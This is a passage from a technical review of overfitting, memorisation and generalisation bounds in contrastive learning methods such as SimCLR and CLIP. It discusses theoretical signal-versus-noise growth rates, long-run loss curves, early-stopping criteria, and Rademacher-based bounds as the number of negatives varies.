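Here η is the learning rate, h is the neuron's output, pᵢ is the probability of picking the partner, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of picking negative j. The factor aᵢ is 1 if the neuron responds to the example's signal and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is defined the same way for the noise. In each bracket, the first term pulls the views of the example together and the second pushes the negatives away.

The main difference between the two updates is the sum over i. Every example whose signal the neuron responds to contributes to γ, but only example i raises ρᵢ.

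Early in training, pᵢ is small, so 1 − pᵢ is close to 1. Huang and colleagues use only negatives with the opposite label, so a neuron that responds to the anchor's signal gives 0 for the negatives' signal, and the push term for γ vanishes. About half the examples activate the neuron. Each step therefore multiplies its response to the signal by about 1 + η‖μ‖²/(2mτ). It multiplies the response to a memorised noise vector by about 1 + ησ²d/(nmτ), because the squared length of a noise vector is close to σ²d. The ratio of the two growth rates is

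$$
\frac{\text{signal growth}}{\text{noise growth}} \approx \frac{n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}
$$

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. The response to noise grows faster than the response to signal when n·SNR² is below about 2, and the proof requires a value of at most 1.8. Both responses grow exponentially, so a modest difference in rates soon becomes a large difference in size. Huang and colleagues prove that the signal coefficient is still small when the noise coefficients become large, and that this imbalance lasts while the training loss falls almost to zero.

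In their simulation, n is 100, d is 2,000, μ has length 5 and σ is 1, so n·SNR² is 1.25. By the formula, the response to the signal grows only about 75-fold while the response to the noise grows a thousandfold. After training, a classifier that used the encoder's output stayed near 50% accuracy on test data, no better than guessing. The growth rates also suggest why more data helps, since with 160 examples instead of 100, the two responses would grow equally fast.

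The outcome resembles that of the look-up encoder. The trained neurons have learned little of the signal, and they barely respond to a new example's noise because it is nearly at right angles to all the memorised noise vectors. The held-out contrastive loss should therefore be near chance. This prediction is an inference from the formulas, because Huang and colleagues' theorem concerns a different measure, classification error on test data with a changed signal.

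The result also depends on weak augmentation, which keeps almost all of the example's noise in the altered copy. Wen and Li's masks instead leave the two views with independent noise.

### Why a second modality changes the outcome

Huang and colleagues then pair each example with one from a second modality, as CLIP pairs images with captions. The caption has the same label as the image, but its noise is independent of the image's and its signal is C times as strong.

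Each encoder now learns from the other's output. Let A be the image encoder's response to its signal and B the caption encoder's response to its own. Early in training, for neurons that respond to both signals, the updates are approximately

$$
A^{(t+1)} = A^{(t)} + c\,B^{(t)}, \qquad B^{(t+1)} = B^{(t)} + c\,C^2 A^{(t)}, \qquad c = \frac{\eta\|\mu\|^2}{2m\tau}
$$

Multiplying the first equation by C and adding the second shows that each step multiplies CA + B by 1 + cC. The signal therefore grows C times as fast as before in both encoders. Memorised noise grows at about the same rate as with one modality, because the caption's noise is no stronger than the image's. The ratio of the signal's growth rate to the noise's becomes C·n·SNR²/2.

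In the simulation C is 3, so the ratio rises from 0.63 to 1.9. The signal now grows a thousandfold while the noise grows about 40-fold, and test accuracy approaches 100%. However, the proof for two modalities does not cover this simulation, because it requires n·SNR² to be at least 1.7 and C to be above 2.66, and n·SNR² here is 1.25. Both proofs apply to the same data only when n·SNR² is between 1.7 and 1.8.

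In this model, the ratio differs from that with one modality only because the signal is stronger. If C were 1, the ratios would be equal, even though the noise in the two views is independent. Independence doesn't change the ratio because the pairs are fixed, so an encoder can memorise which noise vectors belong together. Memorising is also its only way to match an image with a caption that describes something else. Fresh augmentations prevent this more effectively than independent noise alone because they replace the noise before the network can memorise a particular pair.

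Huang and colleagues also tested the methods on images of coloured digits, and reversed the usual link between colour and digit in the test set. Accuracy was 82.13% with images and captions and 12.68% with images alone. This is weak evidence about memorisation, because thousands of images share a colour. The method that used captions also had information that the image-only method lacked, because its idealised text encoder turned captions directly into labels for digit and colour.

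### How far apart negatives can go

The loss also falls when negatives move apart, but they can only move so far without separating the positive pairs. Suppose the two views of every image have identical vectors, so that n images give n vectors of length 1. The squared length of their sum is n + n(n − 1)s, where s is the average similarity between different images. A squared length cannot be negative, so s cannot be less than −1/(n − 1). With three images the limit is −0.5, reached when the vectors are 120 degrees apart. With 512 images it is about −0.002.

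Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*, prove what happens beyond this limit:

$$
\text{average positive similarity} \;\le\; 1 + \left(\text{average negative similarity} + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)
$$

If the average negative similarity falls below −1/(n − 1), the bracket is negative and perfect alignment is impossible. In an extreme case, the encoder places all first views at the north pole of the sphere and all second views at the south pole. Each first view is then as far as possible from the second views of other images, but it is just as far from the second view of its own image. Lee and colleagues recommend that the loss also compare first views with first views and second views with second views, which penalises this arrangement.

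The optimum of InfoNCE stays within the limit. When a single batch contains the whole training set, Lee and colleagues prove that the best encoder gives positive pairs a similarity of 1 and every negative pair a similarity of −1/(n − 1). This is the look-up encoder with its vectors spread as widely as possible. The proof assumes that different images share no views, the opposite of the assumption behind augmentation overlap.

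The limit matters for some other losses, such as the sigmoid loss, which scores each pair separately using a scale t and an offset b. A low offset gives more weight to the negatives. With 512 images and t = 10, Lee and colleagues' condition predicts imperfect alignment at b = 0 and perfect alignment at b = 10.

In one trained encoder, the similarities between images varied much more than they would in the look-up solution. Lee and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured the similarities between different training images. The variance of these similarities was 0.165 with batches of 32 and 0.140 with batches of 512. For a look-up table with random directions in 128 dimensions, it would be 0.008.

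Small batches can cause some of the spread, because the loss pushes apart only images in the same batch. But in Lee and colleagues' theory, where the same images stay together in every batch, this effect adds a variance of at most about 0.032 for batches of 32 and 0.002 for batches of 512. Most of the measured spread must have another cause, and a likely one is that similar photographs keep similar vectors.

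### Assumptions that fail in deep networks

Some of the proofs require far more dimensions than real inputs or encoders have. Huang and colleagues' theorem requires the input dimension d to be at least of the order of n², where n is the number of training images. For a million images, that means about a trillion numbers per input, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Lee and colleagues' result on the best encoder requires its output vectors to have at least n − 1 dimensions, which is nearly a million for the same dataset. SimCLR uses 128.

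The networks are also too simple to represent those used in practice. Wen and Li, and Huang and colleagues, study a single layer of neurons and inputs in which signal and noise are separate from the start. They don't normalise the lengths of the vectors, while SimCLR compares only directions. Wen and Li also adjust the neurons' thresholds by hand during training. A deep network builds new features from earlier ones, so a detail that is noise in one layer can become part of a useful pattern in the next. The growth rates above therefore can't predict when a ResNet-50 will start to memorise.

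Huang and colleagues use only negatives with the opposite label, which requires the labels that self-supervised learning does without. This choice affects the result even in their own model. With random negatives, about half would share the anchor's label and counteract the signal. Early in training, this would roughly halve the signal's growth rate, so n·SNR² would have to exceed about 4 rather than 2 for the signal to grow faster than the noise. With a thousand equally common classes instead of two, the slowdown would be negligible.

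Random negatives also limit how far the signal alone can lower the loss. If an encoder has learned the two labels perfectly and nothing else, about 255 of 511 random negatives have the same vector as the anchor's partner, so the loss cannot fall below about 5.5, compared with 6.24 for guessing. To go lower, the encoder must distinguish examples with the same label, which in this model differ only in their noise.

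## Loss curves over long training runs

Researchers have to train a deep network for a long time and keep measuring to learn whether and when it overfits. Rabin and colleagues trained SimCLR for up to 5,000 epochs and tracked the loss on validation images throughout.

### 5,000 epochs on pictures of vehicles

The network was a ResNet-18, which is smaller than a ResNet-50, and it was trained on four classes from CIFAR-10: aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries. Each class has 5,000 training images, so the training set had at most 20,000. The random alterations were crops, flips, colour changes, conversion to greyscale and blur.

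The gap between the validation and training losses widened, and after about epoch 500 the validation loss began to rise. Using different numbers of negatives for training and validation could distort the gap, but it could not make the validation loss rise if Rabin and colleagues scored the validation images in the same way at every epoch. The rise is therefore stronger evidence of overfitting than a gap alone. But they report neither the batch size nor the temperature, so the size of the rise is hard to compare with losses from other studies.

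They then split the validation loss into its two terms. They call the alignment term, −s⁺/τ, the "positive similarity", although it rises as the two views of an image become less similar. The alignment term fell at first but soon began to rise, earlier than the total loss did, while the denominator term kept falling.

Rabin and colleagues conclude that the alignment term drives the overfitting. In their account, the encoder learns to match views of training images only and can no longer match views of new ones. The vectors of all validation images then move apart, even those of positive pairs.

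The curves show that views of the same validation image became less similar. They are weaker evidence that everything moved apart, because the denominator term also includes the positive and would fall somewhat even if no negative moved.

If the negatives stay where they are, a drop in the partner's similarity always raises an anchor's loss, because the automatic fall in the denominator term is smaller than the rise in the alignment term. Yet the average validation loss kept falling for a while after the alignment term had started to rise, so the encoder must still have been improving in some other way. Most likely it was still separating the negatives. It could also have been getting better at hard pairs while losing a little similarity on easy ones, which barely raises the loss. After about epoch 500, the automatic effect could account for the whole fall in the denominator term. A curve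 for the negatives alone would have shown whether they also contributed.

Rabin and colleagues also split only the validation loss into separate terms. If the alignment term rose on training images over the same epochs, the encoder was losing some alignment in exchange for better separation on all images, and the term's rise on validation images would not be a sign of overfitting. The total loss would still show that the network overfitted, but the alignment term might not be the cause.

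The dataset was very small for the network. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, or more than 500 for each training image, compared with about 18 per image for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Epoch 500 therefore doesn't indicate when a larger run will overfit. The experiment also didn't test the encoder on a downstream task, so the encoder may have been just as useful at epoch 5,000 as at epoch 500. Much of the overfitting could have been in the projection head, which users discard.

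### Accuracy in early and late layers

Qiang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization and Causal Explanation in Self-Supervised Learning*, tracked downstream accuracy instead of held-out loss. They trained networks with five self-supervised methods on five image datasets, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, and saved a copy of each network every 5 epochs. For each copy, they trained one classifier on the output of an early layer and another on that of the last layer, then measured the accuracy of both on test images. Accuracy from the last layer rose, then fell and settled below its peak, while accuracy from the early layer rose and stayed level.

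Of the five methods, only SimCLR uses negatives. BYOL trains one network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy, SwAV matches the cluster assignments of two views, and Barlow Twins and VICRegL penalize redundancy between the components of a vector. The decline therefore does not depend on negatives. All five methods reward similar outputs for two views of one image, so this part of the loss could be the cause, but Qiang and colleagues did not measure it separately.

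Huang and colleagues suspected that a shrinking learning rate caused the decline in downstream performance in their runs. Qiang and colleagues tested four learning-rate schedules, including a constant rate, for SimCLR, BYOL and VICRegL. Accuracy rose, fell and then settled with all four schedules. This counts against the schedule as the main cause, at least for test accuracy on the dataset used in training.

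Qiang and colleagues call the decline memorisation, but they did not compare encoders trained with and without particular images. They also trained their classifiers on the encoder's own training images. If late training changes those images' vectors in ways that do not carry over to test images, the classifier will do worse on the test images even if their vectors are as informative as before. Training the classifier on labelled images that were not used to train the encoder would show how much of the decline comes from this mismatch.

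The decline within runs also seems to conflict with their ImageNet results, in which SimCLR's accuracy at the end of training rose with training length, from 66.5% after 100 epochs to 68.6% after 200, 69.2% after 400 and 70.4% after 1,000. Both findings can be true if each run peaks before its end but longer runs still finish higher. Someone who saw only the falling part of one curve might wrongly conclude that a shorter run would have been better.

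The proposed remedy, the Undoing Memorization Mechanism (UMM), freezes a trained encoder up to the early layer, then trains the remaining layers for another 200 epochs on the same images. An inner step applies the original loss and pulls the distribution of the last layer's outputs towards that of the early layer. An outer step increases the *coding rate reduction* of the last layer. This measure is roughly the number of bits needed to store the vectors together, minus the number needed when similar vectors are stored in groups. It is high when the vectors form compact groups that point in many different directions. During ordinary training, it closely tracked test accuracy.

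UMM raised SimCLR's accuracy from 91.80% to 92.93% on CIFAR-10, and from 70.4% to 73.1% on ImageNet after 1,000 epochs of ordinary training. The gain was larger on a version of CIFAR-100 with very uneven class sizes, where accuracy rose from 47.65% to 58.27%.

Some of the improvement may simply come from the extra 200 epochs. The ImageNet results allow a rough check, because 200 ordinary epochs followed by UMM can be set against 400 ordinary epochs:

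| Method | 200 epochs | 200 epochs, then UMM | 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 68.6 | 71.4 | 69.2 |
| MoCo | 67.5 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| Barlow Twins | 69.1 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| SimSiam | 70.0 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| BYOL | 71.1 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| VICRegL | 71.4 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| RELIC v2 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 73.9 |

UMM beats ordinary training by an average of 2.1 points when the ordinary run lasts 200 epochs, but by only 0.5 when it lasts 400, and for three of the seven methods the 400-epoch run did better than UMM. UMM improved SimCLR and MoCo, the two standard contrastive methods in the table, more than the extra training did. This is some evidence that UMM repairs a real problem in the late layers, but not that the problem is memorisation.

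### When labels define the positive pairs

Audibert, Gauffre and Amini (2024), in *Multi-Label Contrastive Learning*, report that contrastive losses resist overfitting and keep benefiting from longer training. They trained networks from random starting weights for different numbers of epochs, using images that each carry several labels, such as "person" and "bicycle". Performance kept improving with most of the contrastive losses, but with ZLPR, a non-contrastive ranking loss, it peaked early and then declined, most clearly on NUS-WIDE, a collection of Flickr photographs.

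This doesn't contradict the SimCLR run. Audibert and colleagues use labels to choose the positives, so two different photographs of bicycles can form a positive pair. An encoder that memorised each photograph separately would fail to match them. It could still memorise each photograph's label, as an ordinary classifier can, but training with the labels encourages it to learn what bicycles have in common. Audibert and colleagues also measured performance at predicting labels, which could have improved while a held-out contrastive loss was rising.

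Using labels did not prevent overfitting with every contrastive loss. The simplest label-based loss, which weights each positive pair by the share of labels the two images have in common, also peaked early and declined. The others also adjust for how common each label is, learn a reference vector for each label, or do both. The curves do not show which of these additions matters for overfitting.

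### Repeated image–caption pairs

CLIP-style training falls between these cases. Each image has its own caption as its positive, but similar images often have similar captions. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 30 combinations of image and text encoder for 40 epochs on CC3M (2.9 million pairs) and, separately, for 35 epochs on CC12M (10.9 million pairs).

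When the largest image encoder (352 million weights) was trained on CC3M, the training loss kept falling, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet levelled off or fell after 20 epochs. On CC12M, training loss and accuracy both improved until the end. The CC12M runs took more training steps and repeated each pair 35 times, so neither the number of steps nor the number of repeats alone can explain the decline on CC3M. The most likely explanation is that CC3M's 2.9 million pairs were too few for a network of that size, since an image encoder with 86 million weights showed a milder version of the same pattern. However, the two datasets also differ in how their makers filtered them.

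Scaling laws for repeated data predict loss from the amount of training, and they usually describe diminishing returns. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), each repeat reduces the usefulness of an image–caption pair by a constant fraction. Repeats eventually become almost worthless but never harmful, so this rule is better suited to a loss curve that levels off than to one that starts rising again.

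Char and colleagues also held out 24,576 pairs from CC12M and retrained three image encoders, each once with a small text encoder and once with the largest one (145 million weights). The larger text encoder had a higher held-out loss at the end of training, but at every epoch after the first it was better at finding the right caption for a held-out image and the right image for a caption.

One reason may be the temperature, which CLIP learns during training. CLIP stores it as a *logit scale*, which equals one divided by the temperature and multiplies each similarity. The models with the larger text encoder learned higher scales, and a higher scale increases the loss on wrong choices.

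The scale cannot explain the whole difference, however. Suppose a model gives the right caption a probability p, and someone multiplies its logit scale by a factor c greater than 1. The new probability is pᶜ divided by the sum of all the candidates' probabilities raised to the power c. That sum is at most 1, so the new probability is at least pᶜ and the loss grows at most c-fold. Running this backwards gives the lowest loss that each large model could have at the small model's scale:

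| Image encoder (weights) | Held-out loss, small text encoder | Held-out loss, large text encoder | Logit scales, small and large | Lowest possible loss of the large model at the small model's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.42 | 3.05 | 82.4 and 91.7 | 2.74 |
| 50 million | 1.88 | 2.40 | 80.2 and 90.8 | 2.12 |
| 86 million | 1.99 | 2.23 | 84.5 and 89.3 | 2.11 |

In all three cases the large model would still have the higher loss. It picks the right partner more often, but when it is wrong it must tend to be wrong by a wider margin. A model can therefore match held-out pairs better and still have a higher held-out loss. This may also have happened in the SimCLR run on vehicles, but Rabin and colleagues did not report how often the encoder picked the right partner.

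The largest text encoder did worse than the best smaller one on zero-shot accuracy as well as held-out loss, averaging 37.6% over three runs against 38.4% when the image encoder had 86 million weights. Linear probes did not get worse. Char and colleagues attribute the zero-shot drop to overfitting by the text encoder, by which they mean that transfer gets worse while the fit to the training data improves. In support of this explanation, when they doubled weight decay, which penalises large weights, for the text encoder alone, the training loss went up and zero-shot accuracy rose to 39.3%. Their recipe crops images at random but lists no changes to captions, so each caption presumably recurs word for word, which would make it easier to memorise.

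*Captured by Captions* (2025) found less memorisation and higher linear-probe accuracy when training used each of about 7 million pairs only once than when it repeated data. But other models in the paper were trained on COCO, a much smaller collection of captioned photographs, so the variety of the data may also have contributed.

Fine-tuning can change a CLIP model's performance within a few epochs. *ERCLIP* (2026) adapted CLIP to long captions using COCO. Over five epochs, retrieval with long captions fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points, while retrieval on COCO rose by 0.5 to 1.2 points for the smaller models. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) compared runs of 1 to 10 epochs and found that long-caption retrieval gained only 0.2% after epoch 7, when short-caption retrieval was starting to decline.

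This apparent overfitting may have more to do with the kind of data than with its repetition. In a separate test, *ERCLIP* used a one-epoch schedule and varied the number of pairs from 1,000 to 50,000. As the number of pairs grew, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.5% to 59.7%, while retrieval on COCO rose from 40.8% to 49.3%. More new examples produced the same kind of trade-off as more epochs. A held-out set drawn from COCO would have shown the improvement but not the drop in ImageNet accuracy.

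### Stopping when the alignment term turns

Rabin and colleagues suggest ending training when the alignment term on validation images starts to rise, which saves time because this happens before the total loss starts to rise. They did not test whether this produces a better encoder. In their curves, the validation loss is still falling at that point.

The alignment term is also a poor target by itself, because an encoder that gives every image the same vector has perfect alignment but is useless. Some loss of similarity between views may be acceptable as training spreads different images apart. Comparing the alignment term on training and validation images, scored in the same way, would make more sense. If it worsens on both, the encoder is probably trading alignment for separation. If it worsens only on validation images, overfitting is the better explanation.

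Even then, whether to stop training depends on how the encoder will be used. In the CLIP experiments, larger text encoders worsened the alignment of images and captions from COCO but spread the images' vectors more evenly. Zero-shot classification, which compares images with text, usually got worse, while linear probes, which use only the image encoder, held steady or improved. The experiments compared different models rather than epochs of one run, but they show that alignment can worsen without making the image encoder worse.

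Labelled examples from the intended task are a better guide, where they exist. Without them, the coding rate reduction is one candidate. On CIFAR-10, Qiang and colleagues computed it in 4 seconds, while training and testing a linear classifier took 93 seconds. For segmentation, Dai and colleagues score each saved copy of the model by how well the vectors of image patches separate into clusters and how many dimensions they use. They keep up to three copies, taken from the highest local peaks in the score. Across sixteen methods, this improved the overlap between predicted and true regions by 3.0 points on average. They found that several older label-free measures, designed for whole-image tasks, tended to give higher scores to copies that were worse at segmentation.

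Stopping a long run early also differs from planning a short one, because many schedules lower the learning rate gradually. A checkpoint saved halfway through has missed the small final steps that usually improve accuracy. If the checkpoint from epoch 300 of a 1,000-epoch run looks best, it is worth training again with a schedule that ends at epoch 300. An upturn in the alignment term is a reason to save a checkpoint and test it on the intended task, but it is not strong enough evidence to end the run.

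## Mathematical bounds on the gap between training and held-out loss

Loss curves describe one network on one dataset, whereas a *generalisation bound* applies to every encoder in some family. It is a theorem that, with high probability (at least 95%, for instance), the population loss of every encoder in the family is at most its training loss plus a penalty. Held-out loss estimates the population loss, so the penalty is an upper limit on the generalisation gap.

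The theorem has to hold for every encoder in the family because training chooses the encoder after seeing the data. Searching a huge number of encoders for the lowest training loss will tend to find one whose training loss is low partly by luck.

### How well a family of encoders can fit noise

Most of the bounds for contrastive learning rely on *Rademacher complexity*. Toss a coin for each of n training examples, and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then search the family for the encoder whose losses best match the tosses, high on the heads and low on the tails. If ℓ(f, zᵢ) is the loss of encoder f on example i, the complexity is the best match, averaged over all possible tosses:

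$$
\mathfrak{R} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\,\sup_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,\ell(f, z_i)\right]
$$

The tosses are noise, so a high value means the family can fit noise. A family with one encoder has a complexity of 0, because heads and tails cancel on average. A very flexible family might be able to give any chosen examples a loss of 0 and the rest a loss of 6.24, the loss for random guessing with 511 negatives. Its best match to the tosses puts 6.24 on every head and 0 on every tail, so its complexity is 3.12.

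The standard bound is then

$$
\text{population loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + 2\,\mathfrak{R} + 3B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}
$$

where B is the largest possible loss and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For the flexible family, 2ℜ is 6.24, so an encoder with a training loss of 0 could still be guessing on new images. The last term allows for an unlucky sample and is usually small. With a million examples, 511 negatives, a temperature of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, it is 0.11. The hard part is to limit the complexity.

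### How the penalty depends on the number of negatives

*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019; also cited under Saunshi's name) sets up the framework that most later work uses. The training data are n independent tuples, each with an anchor, its partner and k negatives. Apart from constants, the main part of the paper's bound on the gap between training and held-out loss is √k times a complexity term, divided by n.

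This penalty grows like k√(d/n), where d is the number of coordinates per vector, although later papers disagree on whether it grows like √k or k. The formula contains an explicit √k, and the complexity term contributes another. That term uses a coin toss for every coordinate of every vector in every tuple, which makes (k + 2)dn tosses, and sums of this kind typically grow with the square root of the number of tosses.

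This makes the bound useless for methods with many negatives. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* that with MoCo's 65,536 negatives, the bound would need at least 65,536² × d training examples to be informative. For d = 128 dimensions, that is about 550 billion examples, while ImageNet has 1.3 million images.

The explicit √k comes from how the proof measures a change in the encoder. If each of the k exponents in the loss changes by 0.01, the whole change has Euclidean length 0.01√k, or 2.56 with MoCo's queue. Lei and colleagues use the largest single change instead. When no exponent rises by more than 0.01, the sum inside the loss grows by a factor of at most e^0.01, so its logarithm rises by at most 0.01, however many negatives there are. They then split each tuple into k triples with one negative each and get a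 penalty that scales as √(d/n) times logarithmic factors, some of which contain k. They also prove that the penalty can shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n when the training loss is close to zero.

Even so, the penalty is far too large to give a useful numerical bound. With 1.3 million tuples, 65,536 negatives per tuple, vectors of length 1 and a temperature of 1, the penalty in Lei and colleagues' theorem is about 84, even with the lowest complexity term their results allow. The loss cannot exceed 13.1 under these conditions, so the theorem does not rule out any amount of overfitting here, although it does show how the penalty scales.

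Whiteley found that Lei and colleagues' bounds can still depend on k, the number of negatives. Their complexity term takes a maximum over the negatives, and their bounds for specific networks include the size of the largest input. Adding negatives can raise this maximum but never lower it. This hardly matters for images, since pixel values have an upper limit, but for inputs without a limit the bound can keep growing. Whiteley's bound replaces the maximum with a kind of average, so the penalty levels off above zero as k grows. The penalty doesn't depend on the encoder's output dimension, but it increases as the temperature falls, which suggests that low temperatures make overfitting worse.

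### Deep networks and reused images

For deep networks, Lei and colleagues' penalty contains the product of the Frobenius norms of all the layers. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights, and it grows with the layer's width even if the layer leaves its input unchanged. Such a layer with a width of 2,048 has a Frobenius norm of about 45, so ten of them contribute a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶.

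*Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong, Ledent and colleagues, 2024) replaces these norms with spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any input, so it is 1 for each of the ten layers, and the product is 1. The paper's basic bound squares this product because the contrastive loss multiplies two outputs of the same network, and an error can enter through both. The penalty also grows with the distance between the trained weights and fixed reference weights, often the starting ones, but it depends on k only through logarithms.

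All these theorems assume independent tuples. Real training violates this assumption badly because every image serves as an anchor in one tuple and as a negative in many others. If no image could appear in two tuples, ImageNet would provide only about 20 tuples with 65,536 negatives each. Whiteley credits Hieu and Ledent with loosening the assumption in 2025 using U-statistics, which are averages over many overlapping groups drawn from the same examples.

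The assumption also affects what counts as n. Rabin and colleagues trained for 5,000 epochs on 20,000 images, with two anchors per image in each epoch, which makes 200 million tuples. Using the number of tuples as n gives a 1/√n of 0.00007, compared with 0.007 for the number of images. The smaller value would be wrong, because the tuples come from new crops of the same 20,000 images.

### Errors from anchors and errors from negatives

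The bounds discussed so far stay the same or get worse as negatives are added. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, prove bounds that improve with more negatives. Their population loss compares each anchor with every negative the data source could produce, instead of with k of them.

In their self-supervised setting, the training data consist of n anchors with their partners, plus one pool of m negatives that all anchors share. For CLIP, the pool could be a fixed list of captions. It can be much larger than a batch. The training loss is

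$$
\hat{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{(s_{ij}-s_i^{+})/\tau}\Big)
$$

where sᵢ⁺ is anchor i's similarity to its partner and sᵢⱼ its similarity to negative j. The formula leaves the positive out of the denominator, as the decoupled loss does, and it averages over the negatives instead of adding them up, so the loss does not rise with log m.

Li and colleagues get from the population loss L to this training loss in two steps. They first keep the n training anchors but compare each with all possible negatives, which gives an intermediate loss Lₙ. Then they replace all possible negatives with the pool of m. The total gap cannot exceed the sum of the two changes:

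$$
|L-\hat{L}| \;\le\; \underbrace{|L-L_n|}_{\text{outer error}} + \underbrace{|L_n-\hat{L}|}_{\text{inner error}}
$$

The outer error comes from having only n anchors, and a Rademacher argument gives it a bound of order 1/√n. The inner error comes from having only m negatives, and its bound is of order 1/√m.

An example shows where the inner error comes from. The anchor image shows a gull, and 1% of all images show other gulls, each with a similarity s of 0.5 to the anchor. All other images have a similarity of 0, and the temperature τ is 0.1. The average of exp(s/τ) over all possible negatives is 2.47, and its logarithm is 0.91. A sample of ten negatives usually contains no gulls, and the logarithm of the sample's average is only 0.27 on average. It rises to 0.73 with 100 negatives and 0.89 with 1,000. The sampled loss is therefore too low on average, even for an encoder that has never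 trained on any of these images.

This bias shrinks like 1/m, but the variation between pools is larger. With 1,000 negatives, a pool typically has a few gulls too many or too few, which shifts the logarithm by about 0.2 in either direction. If every anchor had its own 1,000 negatives, these shifts would cancel over many anchors and leave only the bias. Li and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/m + 1/√n for that case, which they call supervised because labels determine which items are negatives. With a shared pool, a shortage of gulls affects every gull anchor, so averaging over anchors does not remove the shift.

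The table shows both sums for ten million anchors, in thousandths and without constants:

| Negatives (m) | Shared pool: 1/√m + 1/√n | Separate negatives: 1/m + 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.9 | 1.32 |
| 10,000 | 10.3 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 3.48 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

The sum falls substantially only when the larger term shrinks. With a shared pool of 10,000 negatives, doubling the number of anchors reduces the sum only from 10.3 to 10.2, while doubling the pool reduces it to 7.4. Once the pool is much larger than the number of anchors, only adding anchors reduces the sum noticeably. The two terms are equal when m = n for a shared pool and when m = √n, here about 3,200, for separate negatives.

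The constants greatly affect this comparison. For similarities between −1 and 1, the inner term for a shared pool also has a factor of e^(4/τ), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ at a temperature of 0.1. The two terms would then be equal only with more than 10³⁴ negatives per anchor. Taken literally, the bound implies that enlarging the pool will help at any feasible size.

### Tests on vision–language models

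To look for the levelling-off in practice, Li and colleagues trained CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million image–caption pairs, with shared pools of negatives ranging in size from 1% to 100% of the number of pairs. Every run processed 320 million samples. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and retrieval on MSCOCO and Flickr, two collections of captioned photographs.

Performance rose with the size of the pool and then levelled off at a size between √n and n, closer to n. This agrees qualitatively with the theory for shared pools, but three dataset sizes that differ by a factor of at most 2.3 can't establish a scaling law. The smallest pool had 60,000 negatives, about 24 times √n, so the experiment could not have found a threshold near √n.

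The experiment also tested the theorem only indirectly. Li and colleagues measured performance on downstream tasks, not the gap between training and held-out loss. They drew negatives from the same pairs as the anchors, although the proof assumes the two are independent. The number of repeats also differed, because 320 million samples amount to about 53 passes over 6 million pairs but only 23 over 14 million.

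### Different targets for the same training loss

Much of the apparent conflict between the bounds comes from their definitions of the population loss.

| Bound | Negatives in the population loss | Penalty as the number of negatives grows |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | k, from any class | Grows like k |
| Lei and colleagues | k, from any class | Grows with logarithms of k |
| Nong and colleagues | k, from other classes only | Grows with logarithms of k |
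| Whiteley | k, from any source | Settles down |
| Li and colleagues, shared pool | All possible negatives | Falls like 1/√m until the anchors dominate |

A fair measurement of the generalisation gap uses the same k for training and held-out images, so it corresponds to the definitions with k negatives. The bias in the gull example then affects both losses equally and cancels out of the gap. Li and colleagues' result therefore does not show that more negatives reduce overfitting to the anchors. If the pool of negatives is fixed, however, an encoder can also overfit to those negatives, which a held-out test with fresh negatives would reveal.

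Whiteley's results are compatible with Li and colleagues'. When Whiteley compares the training loss with an ideal similarity search instead of the k-negative population loss, the bound gains a term that shrinks like 1/k. With this term and the 1/√n term from the anchors, the bound has the same form as Li and colleagues' bound for separate negatives.

Under another definition of the population loss, the error remains however much data is added. In *On Discriminative Probabilistic Modeling for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2024) study a training loss that compares each anchor with all the negatives in the dataset, much as Li and colleagues do. But their population loss weights every possible item equally, whether common or rare. A stock caption that occurs thousands of times in the training data also occurs thousands of times among the negatives, so the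 training loss gives it more weight than the population loss does. Wang, Lei and colleagues propose estimating how common each item is and adjusting for it.

### From contrastive loss to classification

Knowing the exact held-out contrastive loss would not be enough to show how useful the encoder is. Arora and colleagues connect the two by also assuming that an anchor and its partner are drawn independently from the same hidden class, such as two different photographs of gulls.

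Their argument is simplest with one negative and a loss that equals 1 when the two candidates tie. Replace the vectors of the partner and the negative with the average vectors of their classes. The loss is convex, so averaging first can only lower it. If the negative comes from another class, what remains is the loss of a classifier that compares the anchor with the two class averages. If it comes from the anchor's class, the averages are identical and the loss is 1. With q as the probability that the classes match,

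$$
\text{contrastive loss} \;\ge\; (1-q)\,\text{classification loss} + q
$$

$$
\text{classification loss} \;\le\; \frac{\text{contrastive loss} - q}{1-q}
$$

With ten equally common classes, q is 0.1. If the contrastive loss on fresh data is 0.3, the classification loss averaged over pairs of classes is at most 0.22. Since each wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, the error rate is also at most 22%. In an experiment with partners from the same class, Arora and colleagues found that the classification loss roughly followed the held-out contrastive loss during training.

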